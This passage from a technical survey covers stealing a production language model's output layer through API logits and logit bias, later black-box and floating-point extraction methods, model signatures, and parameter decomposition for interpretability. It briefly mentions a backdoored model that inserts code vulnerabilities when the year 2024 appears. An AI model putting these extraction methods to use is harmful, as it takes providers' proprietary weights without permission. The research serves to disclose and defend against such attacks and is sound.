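According to the blog post that accompanied *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini and colleagues had the idea for the attack in 2020 but only realised in October 2023 that it would work on commercial interfaces. They warned providers that December. Google changed its interface after a 90-day disclosure period, and OpenAI followed on March 3, 2024. Anthropic's models were not vulnerable because its interface offered no logit bias.

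OpenAI stopped the bias from affecting the log probabilities it reported. Recovery was still possible but took more queries. An investigator can raise a token's bias until the model outputs that token, and the bias needed equals the gap between its logit and the highest one. The best version of this search took 3.7 queries per logit, compared with 0.25 for the original method. Carlini and colleagues also showed that a provider could fake a model's width by adding small random components to the final vector and inserting matching columns in the matrix. They used this method to make GPT-2 Small look like a model of width 1,024.

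### What interfaces expose in 2026

Access to probabilities now varies between providers. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports that 164 of the 710 working endpoints tested on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from many companies, returned log probabilities, usually for 20 tokens. Access can also vary between products from the same company. According to *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026), Google's native Gemini interface doesn't return token log probabilities, but its Vertex AI service does.

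Logit bias has become less common. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) describes an OpenAI interface that still allowed the slower search in mid-2025. By July 2026, *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reported that most commercial providers had removed the feature and showed only the log probability of the chosen token. The second claim is too sweeping, because *Echoes within the Reasoning* (2026) lists an OpenAI interface documented as returning up to 20 alternatives. But without logit bias, users can't choose which tokens they see.

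Ellis and colleagues found a way to estimate the width from the chosen tokens alone. Their prompts were unusual sequences of characters, including Braille and emoji, which made the model's predictions very uncertain. They sampled the next token up to a million times per prompt and collected the tokens that had appeared after many different prompts. The log probabilities of these shared tokens form a table, and the singular-value argument applies to it if the number of shared tokens exceeds the hidden width.

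On 32 open models, the estimated width was wrong by 23 per cent on average. It was exact for four models and within 10 per cent for twelve. For models of about 4 to 30 billion parameters, the average error was around 40 per cent, and even the largest budget was too small to reveal the true width of Llama 3.1 8B. Ellis and colleagues also estimated depth and parameter count from response times, with average errors of about 50 per cent for models above 3 billion parameters. The width estimates typically needed 400 billion tokens per model, which would cost $400,000 at a dollar per million tokens, whereas Carlini and colleagues had found exact widths for a few dollars.

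Chen and Gong (2026), in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, found that where an interface still accepts a bias, a computer's rounding can reveal a constant added to every logit, which even the complete softmax probabilities don't reveal. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and two tokens both have a logit of 9.98. Adding a bias of 0.01 to one of them raises it to 9.99 and breaks the tie. If both logits were 99.8, adding 0.01 would give 99.81, which rounds back to 99.8, and the tie would remain. The investigator can tell the two cases apart from the token the model picks.

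Real computers keep more digits, but their rounding also becomes coarser as numbers grow. For a standard 32-bit format and a known range of possible logits, Chen and Gong recover a pair of logits exactly with at most 52 queries, each returning only a token. In a separate experiment, they used only tokens to recover a small trained model's complete output layer, up to a change of coordinates. A provider can hide the constant by subtracting the largest logit from all of them before adding the bias.

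### From a sphere to an ellipsoid

The change of coordinates is not entirely unrecoverable. Nearly all current language models normalise the final vector just before the unembedding, which gives it an almost fixed length. In the small example, the three final vectors (5, 0), (3, 4) and (−3, 4) all have length 5, so they lie on a circle. The investigator's versions of them, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1.2, 1), lie on an ellipse

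pa² + qab + rb² = 1,

where a and b are the two coordinates. The first point gives p = 1, the second gives r = 1, and the third then gives q = 1.2.

The investigator can use this ellipse to work out how to stretch it back into a circle. This also recovers the angle between the first two final vectors, whose cosine is 0.6. Applying the corresponding correction to the recovered matrix removes every distortion except a rotation or reflection. In wider models, the circle becomes a sphere and the ellipse an ellipsoid. Normalisation layers often multiply each coordinate by a learned number, which the investigator can treat as part of W. They may also add a learned bias, which moves the ellipsoid's centre.

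No query can reveal the remaining rotation, because rotating the whole residual stream and adjusting the matrices connected to it leaves every logit unchanged. Normalisation doesn't prevent this, since rotation preserves a vector's length, so normalising before or after it gives the same result. Stretching changes lengths, which is why the ellipsoid can rule it out. Carlini and colleagues prove that this ambiguity prevents exact recovery of W for all common transformer designs. For a width of 4,096, the unknown rotation has about 8.4 million free parameters.

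Outside knowledge might still narrow the choice of coordinates. Companies often store each weight in only 4 or 8 bits, and Carlini and colleagues point out that perhaps only one choice would make every entry of W an allowed value. Finding it is NP-hard in general, although particular cases could be easier.

Fitting the ellipsoid costs far more than finding the width, because its equation has about h²/2 unknowns for a width of h. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, fitted the ellipsoid of a model with a million parameters and a width of 64. They estimated that collecting enough outputs would cost about $1,000 for babbage-002, $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo and over $16 million for a model with 70 billion parameters. These estimates assume an interface that lets users find the log probability of any token. The fitting takes time proportional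 to h⁶, and they extrapolate that it would take thousands of years for the largest of these models.

This difficulty could make the ellipsoid useful for identifying a model. Someone who knows the ellipsoid can easily check whether a complete list of log probabilities came from that model, while an outsider would struggle to produce a convincing fake list. But the protection is weaker than cryptographic security. *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (2026) notes that finding the ellipsoid takes a lot of work, but the amount grows only polynomially with the model's width.

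### The layer below

The procedure that recovers W and the final vectors up to a rotation doesn't work on the previous layer, because its rank argument depends on the last step being linear. Carlini and colleagues write in their blog post that a single nonlinearity is enough to stop the method, and that it probably can't be extended directly to a whole model.

*The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (Khilar, 2026) adds that the outputs may not determine the layer below. For example, if a neuron computes tanh(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂) and x₂ is always zero, no output depends on w₂.

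Khilar built a larger example of this, a model of width 64. Its last block adds the output of 32 tanh neurons to the block's input and then normalises the sum. The matrix W₁ leading into the neurons has 32 × 64 = 2,048 parameters. However, the vectors that reach the block all lie in an 8-dimensional subspace, so W₁ affects the outputs only through what it does to vectors in that subspace. Describing this takes 32 × 8 = 256 numbers. The other 1,792 degrees of freedom, or 87.5 per cent, have no effect on the outputs. When Khilar made a large change to W₁ in only the unused directions, the logits changed by about 10⁻¹⁴, which is rounding error.

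The number of neurons wasn't identifiable either. Adding a cancelling pair of neurons, like those in Expand-and-Cluster's students, increased the number from 32 to 34 without changing the outputs. Khilar also shows that one can change the coordinates of the 8-dimensional input without changing the set of possible outputs. This is partly because Khilar's investigator sees only that set. Someone who also knew which input produced each output could detect many of these coordinate changes, but still couldn't detect the first two kinds of change.

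The final vectors contain some information about the block. They span 40 dimensions, so the rank method would give a width of 40 instead of 64. But they lie on a curved surface with only about 8 dimensions, much as a circle is a one-dimensional curve that doesn't fit on a line. Khilar estimated this smaller number from how the vectors vary within small neighbourhoods. The difference between 8 and 40 shows that a nonlinear layer has bent the surface, even though most of that layer's weights can't be recovered.

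These results are compatible with the uniqueness theorems for attention and ReLU networks and with Zheng and colleagues' recovery of a complete transformer block, because in those cases the inputs can vary in every direction that matters. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues require a solid region of input space, and Zheng and colleagues could submit any vectors. If Khilar's inputs filled all 64 dimensions, W₁ would have no unused directions and the 1,792 free parameters would disappear. If they filled 48 dimensions, 32 × 16 = 512 free parameters would remain.

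Khilar concludes that the attack stops at one layer because the next layer isn't identifiable, not because researchers lack a suitable technique. The toy model doesn't establish this for deployed models. Khilar built it with only 8 input dimensions, whereas the text sent to a real model may produce activations in many more directions. If so, the nonlinearity and the restriction to tokens could be the main obstacles, and a better algorithm might get further. Khilar leaves a theorem about realistic architectures to future work.

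### Low rank across whole continuations

The softmax bottleneck concerns one next token at a time. In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) looked for a similar pattern across longer texts. They made a table in which each row represents the beginning of a text, called a history, and each column represents a possible continuation, called a future, followed by one more token. Each entry is the logit the model gives that token after reading the history and the future.

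The unembedding alone doesn't force this table to have low rank. With one future, all the rows lie in a space whose dimension is at most the hidden width. But the model computes a new final vector for each combination of history and future, so a second future could double the number of independent directions. With enough futures, all the rows could be linearly independent.

Golowich and colleagues computed such tables for several open models, using up to 10,000 histories and as many futures. The singular values fell roughly as a power of their position in the list. For OLMo-7b the exponent was 0.536, so the hundredth singular value was about a twelfth of the first. When the exponent is above 0.5, the squares of the singular values have a finite sum however large the table becomes, so the number of dimensions needed for a given accuracy stays bounded. Below 0.5, that number grows with the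 table. An untrained version of OLMo-1b had an exponent of 0.374, so training evidently produces the pattern.

However, 0.536 is only slightly above the threshold. If the power law held exactly for an unlimited table, the fixed number of dimensions needed to capture 90 per cent of the sum of squares would be more than 10¹³. The experiments give good evidence that moderate ranks approximate the tested tables usefully, but they don't show that a small number of dimensions describes everything a model does.

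In one experiment, Golowich and colleagues approximated a target prompt's row by a combination of the rows for other prompts. They then generated a continuation of the target by combining the model's logits for those other prompts at each step. This worked even when the other prompts were scrambled text. Over 15 tokens, the predictions were closer to the model's own than an earlier training checkpoint's were. The method needed queries containing the target prompt to calculate the combination, but not to generate the text.

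### Why a copy of the function does not reveal the parts

Golowich and colleagues also prove that a model has exact low rank if and only if a simple network with no attention heads or feed-forward neurons can compute the same function. The network's state is a list of d numbers. After each token, the network multiplies the state by a matrix chosen according to the token and its position, and another matrix turns the state into logits. If the tables of logits at every position have rank at most d, a state of d numbers is enough.

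Two models can therefore give the same probabilities for every text while having different parts. Suppose a transformer of exact low rank continues repeated sequences using two attention heads, as in the circuit described at the start. The equivalent simple network produces the same continuations by multiplying its state by matrices. We couldn't learn from those matrices which heads the transformer used, or even that it had heads. Actual transformers have only approximately low rank, so a simple network of moderate size would imitate them imperfectly, and its parts would be no better a guide to the original's.

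An investigator could obtain such a copy by querying the model. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) gives one algorithm that learns a low-rank model from approximate logits and another that samples text from the learned model. Together they can reproduce the original model's distribution over text, and the guarantee covers only that distribution.

The uniqueness theorems don't contradict this, because they apply only to networks with the same architecture. Konda's theorem, for example, doesn't rule out a different kind of network computing the same function. Expand-and-Cluster could recover a teacher's neurons from its students because the students had the same kind of neurons and imitated the teacher almost perfectly. An investigator who copies a commercial model without knowing its architecture has no such basis for assuming that the copy's parts match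 the original's.

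## Splitting a trained model's weights into components

A copy of a model's behaviour may not have the same parts as the original, so the surest way to study those parts is to examine the original model directly. Someone with access to its weights can read every number in them but can't see which numbers work together. The components in this section are mechanisms, and researchers try to recover them by writing the trained weights as a sum of simpler pieces. Each piece should do one small job, and the model should need only a few of them for any input.

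### Three features in two dimensions

Neurons would be the most convenient components, but a network can store more features than it has neurons or dimensions. Suppose a network has to record which of three features a text has (it is French, it is a poem, it mentions a price) in a vector with only two coordinates. It can give each feature its own direction, with the directions 120 degrees apart:

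(1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87).

The network stores a text as the sum of the directions of its features. It reads back each feature by taking the dot product of the stored vector with that feature's direction and replacing a negative result with zero. For a French text with neither of the other features, the stored vector is (1, 0) and the dot products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so the network reads back the correct values, 1, 0 and 0. For a French poem, it reads back 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which gives the right features at half strength. For a French poem that mentions a price, the three directions cancel and it reads back zero for all three features.

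This is superposition, and it works well when features rarely occur together. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues introduced a toy model of it that uses the same two steps plus a learned bias. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model's directions often form regular polygons when each training input contains few features.

The vector's first coordinate is positive for French and negative for the other two features, while the second distinguishes poems from prices and is zero for French, so neither coordinate represents a single feature. Heads and layers can be poor units too, because a model may spread one representation over several of them. Braun and colleagues point out that a neuron-by-neuron description of a network would be perfectly accurate. But it would be needlessly long, and its entries would mix unrelated functions.

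### Dictionaries of activations

When Braun and colleagues wrote in January 2025, the most popular alternative was sparse dictionary learning. It learns a long list of directions, called the dictionary, so that any activation vector the model produces is approximately a sum of a few of them. It could recover the three directions in the example. A related method, the transcoder, predicts a layer's output from its input using a few active entries, called latents.

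A dictionary has no natural length, and a longer one may replace a single direction with several narrower ones, which researchers call feature splitting. Braun and colleagues give the example of a layer that only multiplies its input by a matrix. A transcoder trained to imitate this layer can keep improving its score by adding latents for ever narrower groups of inputs, even though the layer multiplies them all by the same matrix.

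Dictionaries also reproduce activations imperfectly, and they don't explain why the directions lie where they do. In one dictionary, the direction for Einstein was similar to the directions for physics, Germany and famous people. Braun and colleagues suggest that the model applies the same physics-related mechanisms to everything that lies along the physics direction, but a dictionary lists only the directions, not the mechanisms. The connections between latents in successive layers may also be too dense to follow.

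These criticisms come from researchers who were developing a rival method. For further criticisms, they cite the review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, which one of them, Lee Sharkey, led. However, feature splitting is easy to measure, and later experiments, described below, found it in transcoders.

### Writing the weights as a sum

Parameter decomposition splits the weights instead of the activations. In its current form, each piece is a rank-one matrix UVᵀ. Given an activation vector a, the piece computes the dot product V·a and outputs that multiple of U, so V is the direction it reads from and U the direction it writes to. The pieces should add up to the weight matrix:

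W ≈ U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + … + U_CV_Cᵀ.

In the three-feature network, the matrix that stores the features has their directions as its columns:

[1 −0.5 −0.5; 0 0.87 −0.87].

Each natural piece keeps one column of the matrix and sets the other two to zero. This gives three pieces, although the matrix has rank two. Singular value decomposition, a standard way of splitting a matrix, gives at most as many pieces as the rank, so it couldn't find these three.

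Requiring the pieces to add up to W is a weak constraint, because we can choose any pieces and then add others to make up the difference. We could complete any list of contributors to a log pool in the same way. Parameter decomposition therefore also requires that the model needs few pieces on each input and that changing the rest doesn't affect the output. For example, if a text is in French and has no other feature, we can shrink the poem and price pieces by any amounts without changing the output, because the network reads those features back as zero anyway. If the text is a French poem, we can shrink only the price piece.

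### Ablation in any combination

To apply this requirement, a learned function predicts from the model's activations how important each piece is for the current input. The prediction g is a number between 0 and 1. The method then multiplies the piece by a mask

m = g + (1 − g)r,

where r can be any number between 0 and 1. If g is 1, the mask is always 1 and the piece stays intact. If g is 0, the mask equals r, so the method may remove the piece wholly, partly or not at all. If g is 0.2, then r = 0 gives a mask of 0.2, r = 0.5 gives 0.6 and r = 1 gives 1. An importance of 0.2 therefore doesn't mean that the piece accounts for a fifth of the output. It predicts that one can remove up to 80 per cent of the piece without noticeably changing the output.

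Every piece has its own r, and the masked matrix is

W′ = m₁U₁V₁ᵀ + m₂U₂V₂ᵀ + … + m_CU_CV_Cᵀ.

Ideally, the output with W′ would match the original for every combination of values of r. Training pursues this with three basic losses:

- sum loss = average of (W − ΣUVᵀ)² over all the weights
- reconstruction loss = D(output with W′, output with W)
- importance loss = sum of gᵖ over all the pieces

D measures the difference between two outputs (for language models, the Kullback–Leibler divergence), and p is a positive number. The papers call the first loss "faithfulness", although it measures only how closely the pieces add up to the weights. The importance loss pushes every g towards zero, which widens the range of permitted ablations. The reconstruction loss pushes g back up wherever those ablations damage the output.

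A model with a single weight of 3 shows why the combinations matter. One could write 3 as 3 + 3 − 3 and call the pieces a cat mechanism, a dog mechanism and an unimportant remainder, even though the model doesn't distinguish between cats and dogs. On a text about cats, ablating the last two pieces leaves a weight of 3 and the correct output, so the decomposition looks sparse. Ablating only the remainder shows the mistake, because it leaves a weight of 6. Writing 3 as 1 + 2 wouldn't help either, because both pieces would be important on every input and the importance loss would double.

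### From gradients to random ablation

Attribution-based parameter decomposition, which Braun and colleagues published in January 2025, didn't yet use these masks. Each component was a set of weights as large as the whole network. For every input, the method used gradients to estimate how much each component affected the output. It kept the k components with the largest estimates and trained their sum to reproduce the original network's output. Another loss penalised active components whose matrices had high rank.

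Braun and colleagues argued that requiring the components to sum to the model's weights would prevent feature splitting, because extra components would make the sum wrong. This argument is incomplete, because a remainder that is never active can correct the sum without penalty. For example, a weight of 3 can be split into 3 + 3 − 3, where the −3 is never active.

The method's memory use could also grow with the square of the number of weights, and it worked only for a narrow range of settings, including k, which nobody would know in advance for a real model. Gradient estimates of a component's effect can also be misleading. Suppose a component raises the input of a sigmoid from 0 to 10, which makes the output 0.99995. The curve is so flat there that the gradient estimate of its effect is only about 0.0005, but removing the component lowers the output to 0.5.

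*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, June 2025) addressed these problems. It replaced the full-sized components with rank-one pieces of single matrices, which take far less memory. It also replaced both k and the gradient estimates with learned importances, and drew every r at random between 0 and 1 at each training step. A second reconstruction loss masked one layer at a time, because masking the whole network at once makes training noisy. A mechanism that needs several ranks or layers now appears as several pieces, which someone has to group afterwards.

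### Tests on networks with known mechanisms

The researchers tested both methods on small networks whose mechanisms they thought they knew. In the toy model of superposition, each correct piece should match one column of the weight matrix. The table compares the best-matching pieces with the true columns, and perfect recovery would give 1 in every cell.

| Network | Cosine, attribution-based | Length ratio, attribution-based | Cosine, stochastic | Length ratio, stochastic |
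|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | 0.998 | 0.893 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions | 0.996 | 0.935 | 1.000 | 1.010 |

Both methods found the directions, but the older method's components were about a tenth too short in the smaller network. Bushnaq and colleagues attribute this to its penalty on rank, which acts on the size of the weights. The stochastic method doesn't need that penalty.

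They then inserted an identity matrix, which copies its input, in the middle of the five-feature network. The correct decomposition has five pieces for the features and two for the identity matrix, because it has rank two. All five features pass through the identity matrix, so a method prone to feature splitting might assign a copying piece to each. The stochastic method found the seven correct pieces and left its spare pieces close to zero, whereas the attribution-based method failed.

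A harder test used a network that had to compute x + ReLU(x) for 100 separate inputs using only 50 neurons. Both methods split the matrix leading into the neurons into one part per input. In the matrix leading out, the attribution-based method found about 100 components, roughly one per input. The stochastic method found 50 pieces that tended to be active together, which suggests a single mechanism that passes on the results of all the neurons.

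Bushnaq and colleagues say they were unsure at first which account was right, and they now blame the earlier result on a poor choice of k. The newer decomposition matches the network's use of its neurons more closely. But the disagreement shows that the researchers settled part of the "known" answer using the method they were testing. The toy model of superposition has a milder form of this problem. Braun and colleagues regard its columns as the true mechanisms because they add up to the weights, are simple, and are needed only a few at a time. The method optimises these same criteria. The tests show that training can find the decomposition that best meets the criteria, but they don't independently support the criteria themselves.

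Finally, the researchers spread the neurons over several layers. The attribution-based method worked imperfectly with two layers and poorly with more. The stochastic method worked with three, although its results depended on the random seed.

### Adversarial ablation

Random ablation can miss the worst cases. Suppose 500 supposedly unimportant pieces each raise a logit by 0.01 and another 500 each lower it by 0.01. With random masks the effects nearly cancel, and the logit typically changes by about 0.09. Removing only the 500 pieces that lower the logit would raise it by 5.

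This became a serious problem when researchers moved from toy networks to language models. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) report that after training with random ablation alone, they could find masks that made predictions worse than random guessing. Their new method, adversarial parameter decomposition, therefore adds a second reconstruction loss. An optimiser adjusts the values of r to make the output as wrong as possible, and training then changes the pieces and importances to reduce that error.

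They give two reasons for such a strict test. First, without it, one could invent a separate piece for every training text, plus a remainder to correct the sum. These pieces would reproduce every output but explain nothing about the model, as with the cat and dog pieces on a smaller scale. Second, it should be possible to combine explanations. If one set of pieces explains the output on one text and another set explains it on a second, both sets together should work on both texts. This requires that the extra pieces don't disrupt the output on either text.

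However, a decomposition can't be expected to resist the adversary completely. The thousand small effects in the example could be harmless interference between features in superposition, which cancels out when the model runs normally. When evaluating a decomposition, the researchers therefore make the adversary use the same r for a given piece across a whole batch of texts, so an ablation that exploits accidental noise in one text is unlikely to work on the others. They say they have no fully satisfying answer to how much resistance a decomposition should have.

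The 2026 method also penalises pieces that do several unrelated jobs. A rank-one matrix can sometimes combine two mechanisms that the model uses on different texts, and the importance loss alone gives no reason to separate them. For each piece, let s be the sum of gᵖ over all positions in a batch of text. The new frequency loss is proportional to

s log₂(1 + s), summed over all pieces.

A piece with importance 1 at eight positions contributes 8 log₂ 9, or 25.4. Two pieces that each have importance 1 at four of those positions contribute 18.6 together, so splitting the piece lowers the penalty.

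The method now also treats any difference between W and the sum of the pieces as a remainder whose importance is always zero, and the adversary may remove any part of this remainder.

### A language model in ten thousand pieces

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters, which they had trained on part of the Pile, a large text collection. They decomposed its 24 attention and feed-forward matrices but not the embedding and unembedding. They started with 38,912 pieces, of which 9,972 remained in use. On average, 205 of these, or about 2 per cent, had an importance above zero at each position in a text.

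The next table shows how well the pieces predict text without the remainder. Lower loss is better, and the last column gives the fraction of the original model's training compute needed to reach the same loss.

| Pieces kept | Prediction loss | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| All pieces, with random ablation | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
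| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The small gap in loss matters because late in training even a small improvement takes a great deal of compute. With only the important pieces, the model is about as good as the original was an eighth of the way through its training. For comparison, the researchers cite a dictionary of 16 million latents for GPT-4. Replacing one layer with it gave a model whose loss matched what 10 per cent of GPT-4's training compute would achieve. This comparison is rough because the two models are so different.

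The decomposition resisted adversarial ablation less well the longer the masks were optimised. The divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.83 after 20 optimisation steps, 3.8 after 80 and 40 after 320. A model that gave all 50,277 tokens the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8, so ablating some combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces can make the predictions much worse than uniform guessing. Bushnaq and colleagues consider this a shortcoming and expect that better optimisation could reduce it.

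### Comparison with transcoders

The researchers also trained transcoders on the same model and used them to replace all four feed-forward layers at once. When each method was trained in its usual way, the weight pieces gave a lower prediction loss than the transcoders for the same number of active parts. This was true whether they counted active parts per matrix, active parts per layer or active parameters.

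The comparison favoured the weight pieces because they were trained on the model's final output, while the transcoders were trained to imitate each layer separately. When the researchers trained the transcoders on the final output too, the advantage disappeared. The best set of transcoders raised the loss by 0.18 when each transcoder received the original model's activations, whereas the weight pieces raised it by 0.32 to 0.42 across the tests.

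But transcoders trained on original activations did badly when they had to take one another's slightly inaccurate outputs as input, raising the loss by about 2.9 to 3.5. Those trained on inaccurate inputs did badly on accurate ones, so they had evidently learned to compensate for particular errors as well as to imitate the layers. The weight pieces were much more stable, probably because training had already exposed them to many kinds of ablation.

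Weight pieces also showed less feature splitting than transcoder latents. When the number of available weight pieces increased eightfold, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, by a slightly stricter count than before. The number of transcoder latents in use grew roughly in line with the size of the dictionary. The researchers also found that 57 per cent of the latents in one kind of small transcoder had more than one close match in a larger one, compared with 2.7 per cent of weight pieces. The 2.7 per cent figure is weaker evidence against splitting than the steady number in use, because weight pieces from different runs often have no close match at all.

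### Heads, pronouns and brackets

In the model's second layer, no query or key piece lay exclusively in one attention head, though each should lie mostly within one if heads were the right units of attention. A single query piece and a single key piece, both active almost all the time, direct attention to the preceding tokens in several heads. Removing that query piece greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing other query pieces had little effect.

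To study whole predictions, the researchers searched for the pieces behind one chosen token and traced the connections between them, using methods discussed in the next section. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. A search with adversarial ablation kept 150 pieces. One main route through them carries information about female gender from "princess" to "lost" through attention in the last layer, and another responds to the verb and makes a pronoun more likely.

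A search that switched off the unselected pieces kept only six, which lay on these same two routes and gave "her" a probability of 0.895, higher than the model's own. These six pieces are enough to produce the answer, but they leave out the pieces that suppress other answers. Under adversarial ablation, where an adversary could turn other pieces back on, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005. The set of 150 was also incomplete, since it gave "her" only 0.443 under the same test.

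For "The prince lost", the search found 160 pieces, 95 of which it had also found at the same positions in the princess sentence. Six pieces were again enough to predict "his". Running those six on the princess sentence also produced "his", which suggests that the model predicts a male pronoun unless something indicates otherwise.

In another example, the model has to close the bracket in "< u , v >" and gives the correct bracket a probability of 0.547. Removing two feed-forward pieces from the full model lowers this to 0.046 and shifts probability to other closing symbols. The model apparently still detects that something is open, but not which kind of bracket it is. This is stronger evidence about the two pieces than a label based on the texts that activate them, because it shows what changes when they are removed.

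Bushnaq and colleagues also edited the model by changing a piece that was active at the start of emoticons such as ":)". They changed its write direction to favour the letter "o", which made the model predict surprised faces. Ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples did the same with fewer side effects. Fine-tuning on only ten examples had fewer side effects than the edit on nearby text but more elsewhere. The researchers acknowledge that they picked an especially suitable case.

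### Whether there is a true decomposition

If a model had one correct set of pieces, repeated runs of a good method should find it. The researchers ran the 2026 method with several random seeds and matched each piece to the most similar one in another run. The average cosine similarity was 0.48 for write directions, 0.52 for read directions and 0.28 for whole rank-one pieces. The similarity for whole pieces was 0.01 before training, so the trained pieces match far better than chance, but the runs clearly don't produce the same ones. Transcoders trained in the usual way were more consistent, with similarities of 0.81 and 0.61 for the two kinds tested.

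Some of the disagreement is harmless. Different pairs of rank-one pieces can add up to the same identity matrix, as the earlier curvature example showed. If the model always needs both dimensions, there is no reason to prefer one pair over another. Grouping the pieces into larger components should remove this ambiguity, but the grouped components had a similarity of only 0.32. The researchers hadn't tuned the grouping carefully, so a better procedure might raise the similarity.

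Bushnaq and colleagues reply that there may be no single correct set of components. Networks can perform the same computation in many ways, and many decompositions might describe one network equally well. They also regard consistency as less important than surviving ablation. The transcoder results support this view, since a method can give similar results every time and still describe the model poorly. But their reply also limits what one decomposition can establish. It can lead to a test showing that the model loses track of which bracket is open when certain weights are removed, and that result is true of the model whichever run suggested the test. The further claim that those weights form one of the model's basic units applies only to a particular decomposition, at least until other runs find the same unit.

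Braun and colleagues wanted to describe a network's algorithm independently of its architecture, but their measure of simplicity depends on the rank of each layer's matrices. If two networks performed essentially the same computation, one in a single layer and the other across several, the second would score as more complex. Splitting individual matrices into rank-one pieces introduces the same bias towards layers.

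### Settings, cost and data

The results also depend on the coefficient of the importance loss. In the 100-input network, the stochastic method used several pieces for one input when the coefficient was too low, and split the outgoing matrix into about twice as many pieces as it should have when the coefficient was too high. It would be hard to tell which setting was right in a model whose correct components weren't already known. The 2026 paper reports that the excess splitting largely disappeared after a change that prevented negative masks, so part of the sensitivity came from a flaw in the implementation. But the importance loss and two learning rates still need extensive tuning for each new model.

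Decomposing the 67-million-parameter model took a lot of compute for its size. Training the components took about 13 billion tokens, a quarter of what the model itself had been trained on, and each step also involved several rounds of adversarial optimisation. Going by its listed dimensions, the network that predicts the importances has about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model. A 70-billion-parameter model is about a thousand times larger than the one decomposed, and nobody yet knows how the compute needed or the quality of the decomposition would change at that size. Braun and colleagues point out that dictionaries for every layer of a large model would also take a lot of compute, especially if the connections between them had to be learned too.

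The pieces also depend on the data, because the method estimates importance only on the texts it is run on. For example, the model mentioned earlier inserts vulnerabilities into code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. If the data contained no such prompts, the weights responsible might look unimportant on every input. They would still be in the sum, but nothing in training would separate them into their own piece. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest decomposing a model on a narrow set of texts to save money in a targeted investigation, but this would leave more of its behaviour unexamined.

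## Tracing how components combine inside a trained model

Most of a model's components work on the outputs of earlier ones, so even a correct list of them would not explain how the model chooses a token. This section is about finding which attention heads, feed-forward layers and individual neurons feed which others. Parameter decomposition produces pieces whose connections also have to be traced.

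### How one attention head uses another

The residual stream is a sum, and a head computes its query by multiplying the stream by a matrix, so the query is also a sum, apart from some rescaling, with one term for each earlier component. The same is true of the head's keys and values. Elhage and colleagues therefore distinguish three ways for a head to use an earlier head's output. In query composition, the earlier output changes what the later head looks for. In key composition, it changes which positions match. In value composition, it changes what the later head copies from the positions it attends to.

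The induction head, which continues repeated sequences, is an example of how components combine. Suppose a text contains an unusual surname made of the tokens A and B, followed by other words and then A again. The model should predict B.

In the first layer, a head at B attends to the previous token and adds a record to B's vector that this token was A. In the second layer, the induction head at the later A forms its query from A itself, and this query matches positions whose previous token was A. It matches B because B's key contains the first head's record. The induction head then copies B's value, which comes from B's own embedding rather than from the first head, and this raises the logit of B.

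If the match gives B a score of 5 and nine other positions score 0, the softmax gives B 94 per cent of the attention. Without the first head, B's key would contain nothing about A, so all ten positions would score 0 and get 10 per cent each.

Elhage and colleagues found this circuit in a two-layer model without feed-forward layers. They measured composition by multiplying the matrix one head writes through by the matrix another reads through, then comparing the size of the product with the sizes of the two matrices. The only strong link they reported was key composition with one first-layer head, which attended mainly to the previous token. They later corrected their diagram of these links because of a software bug, but they also had other evidence. The induction heads attended to the right positions in repeated sequences of random tokens, where ordinary word statistics can't help predict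 the next token. The matrices for matching and copying also had mostly positive eigenvalues, as expected of matrices that relate tokens to themselves.

### Why the paths are hard to separate

If we fix the attention weights at the values they take on a particular text, a model without feed-forward layers becomes linear. With one head in each of two layers, its computation is

(1 + H₂)(1 + H₁) = 1 + H₁ + H₂ + H₂H₁,

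where 1 stands for skipping a layer. Each term is a path from the input to the logits, and the terms add up to the output. The last path uses value composition, and it behaves like a single extra head with its own attention pattern. Elhage and colleagues found that removing such two-head paths from their small model made little difference to its predictions, but they suspected that these paths matter more in larger models.

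The number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers with 12 heads each, and in each layer a path can go through any one of the heads or skip attention. That gives 13¹², or about 2 × 10¹³ paths, before counting the feed-forward layers.

Fixing the attention weights also removes the computation that produced them. In the induction example, the expansion would include a path from B through the second head to the logits, but it would not show that the second head attended to B because of the first head. Showing this requires expanding the attention scores as well.

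Feed-forward layers, which Elhage and colleagues say hold two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, cause a different problem because their neurons are nonlinear. Suppose a ReLU neuron receives 3 from one component and −2 from another. It outputs ReLU(3 − 2) = 1. Passing the two inputs through the neuron separately gives 3 and 0, which add up to 3. Removing the first input lowers the output by 1 and removing the second raises it by 2, so measuring contributions this way gives 1 and −2, which add up to −1.

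We can still make the computation linear for any single text. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* writes each operation as a matrix multiplying its input, where the matrix depends on that input. Holding these matrices fixed gives a linear map that reproduces the model's output embedding for that text with a relative error below 10⁻¹³. But a description can be exact for one text and still be wrong about what happens when a component changes. In the ReLU example, the neuron is active, so the fixed map multiplies its input by 1 and the contributions are 3 and −2. If we remove the first input, the fixed map gives −2, but the neuron outputs 0.

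### Jet Expansions

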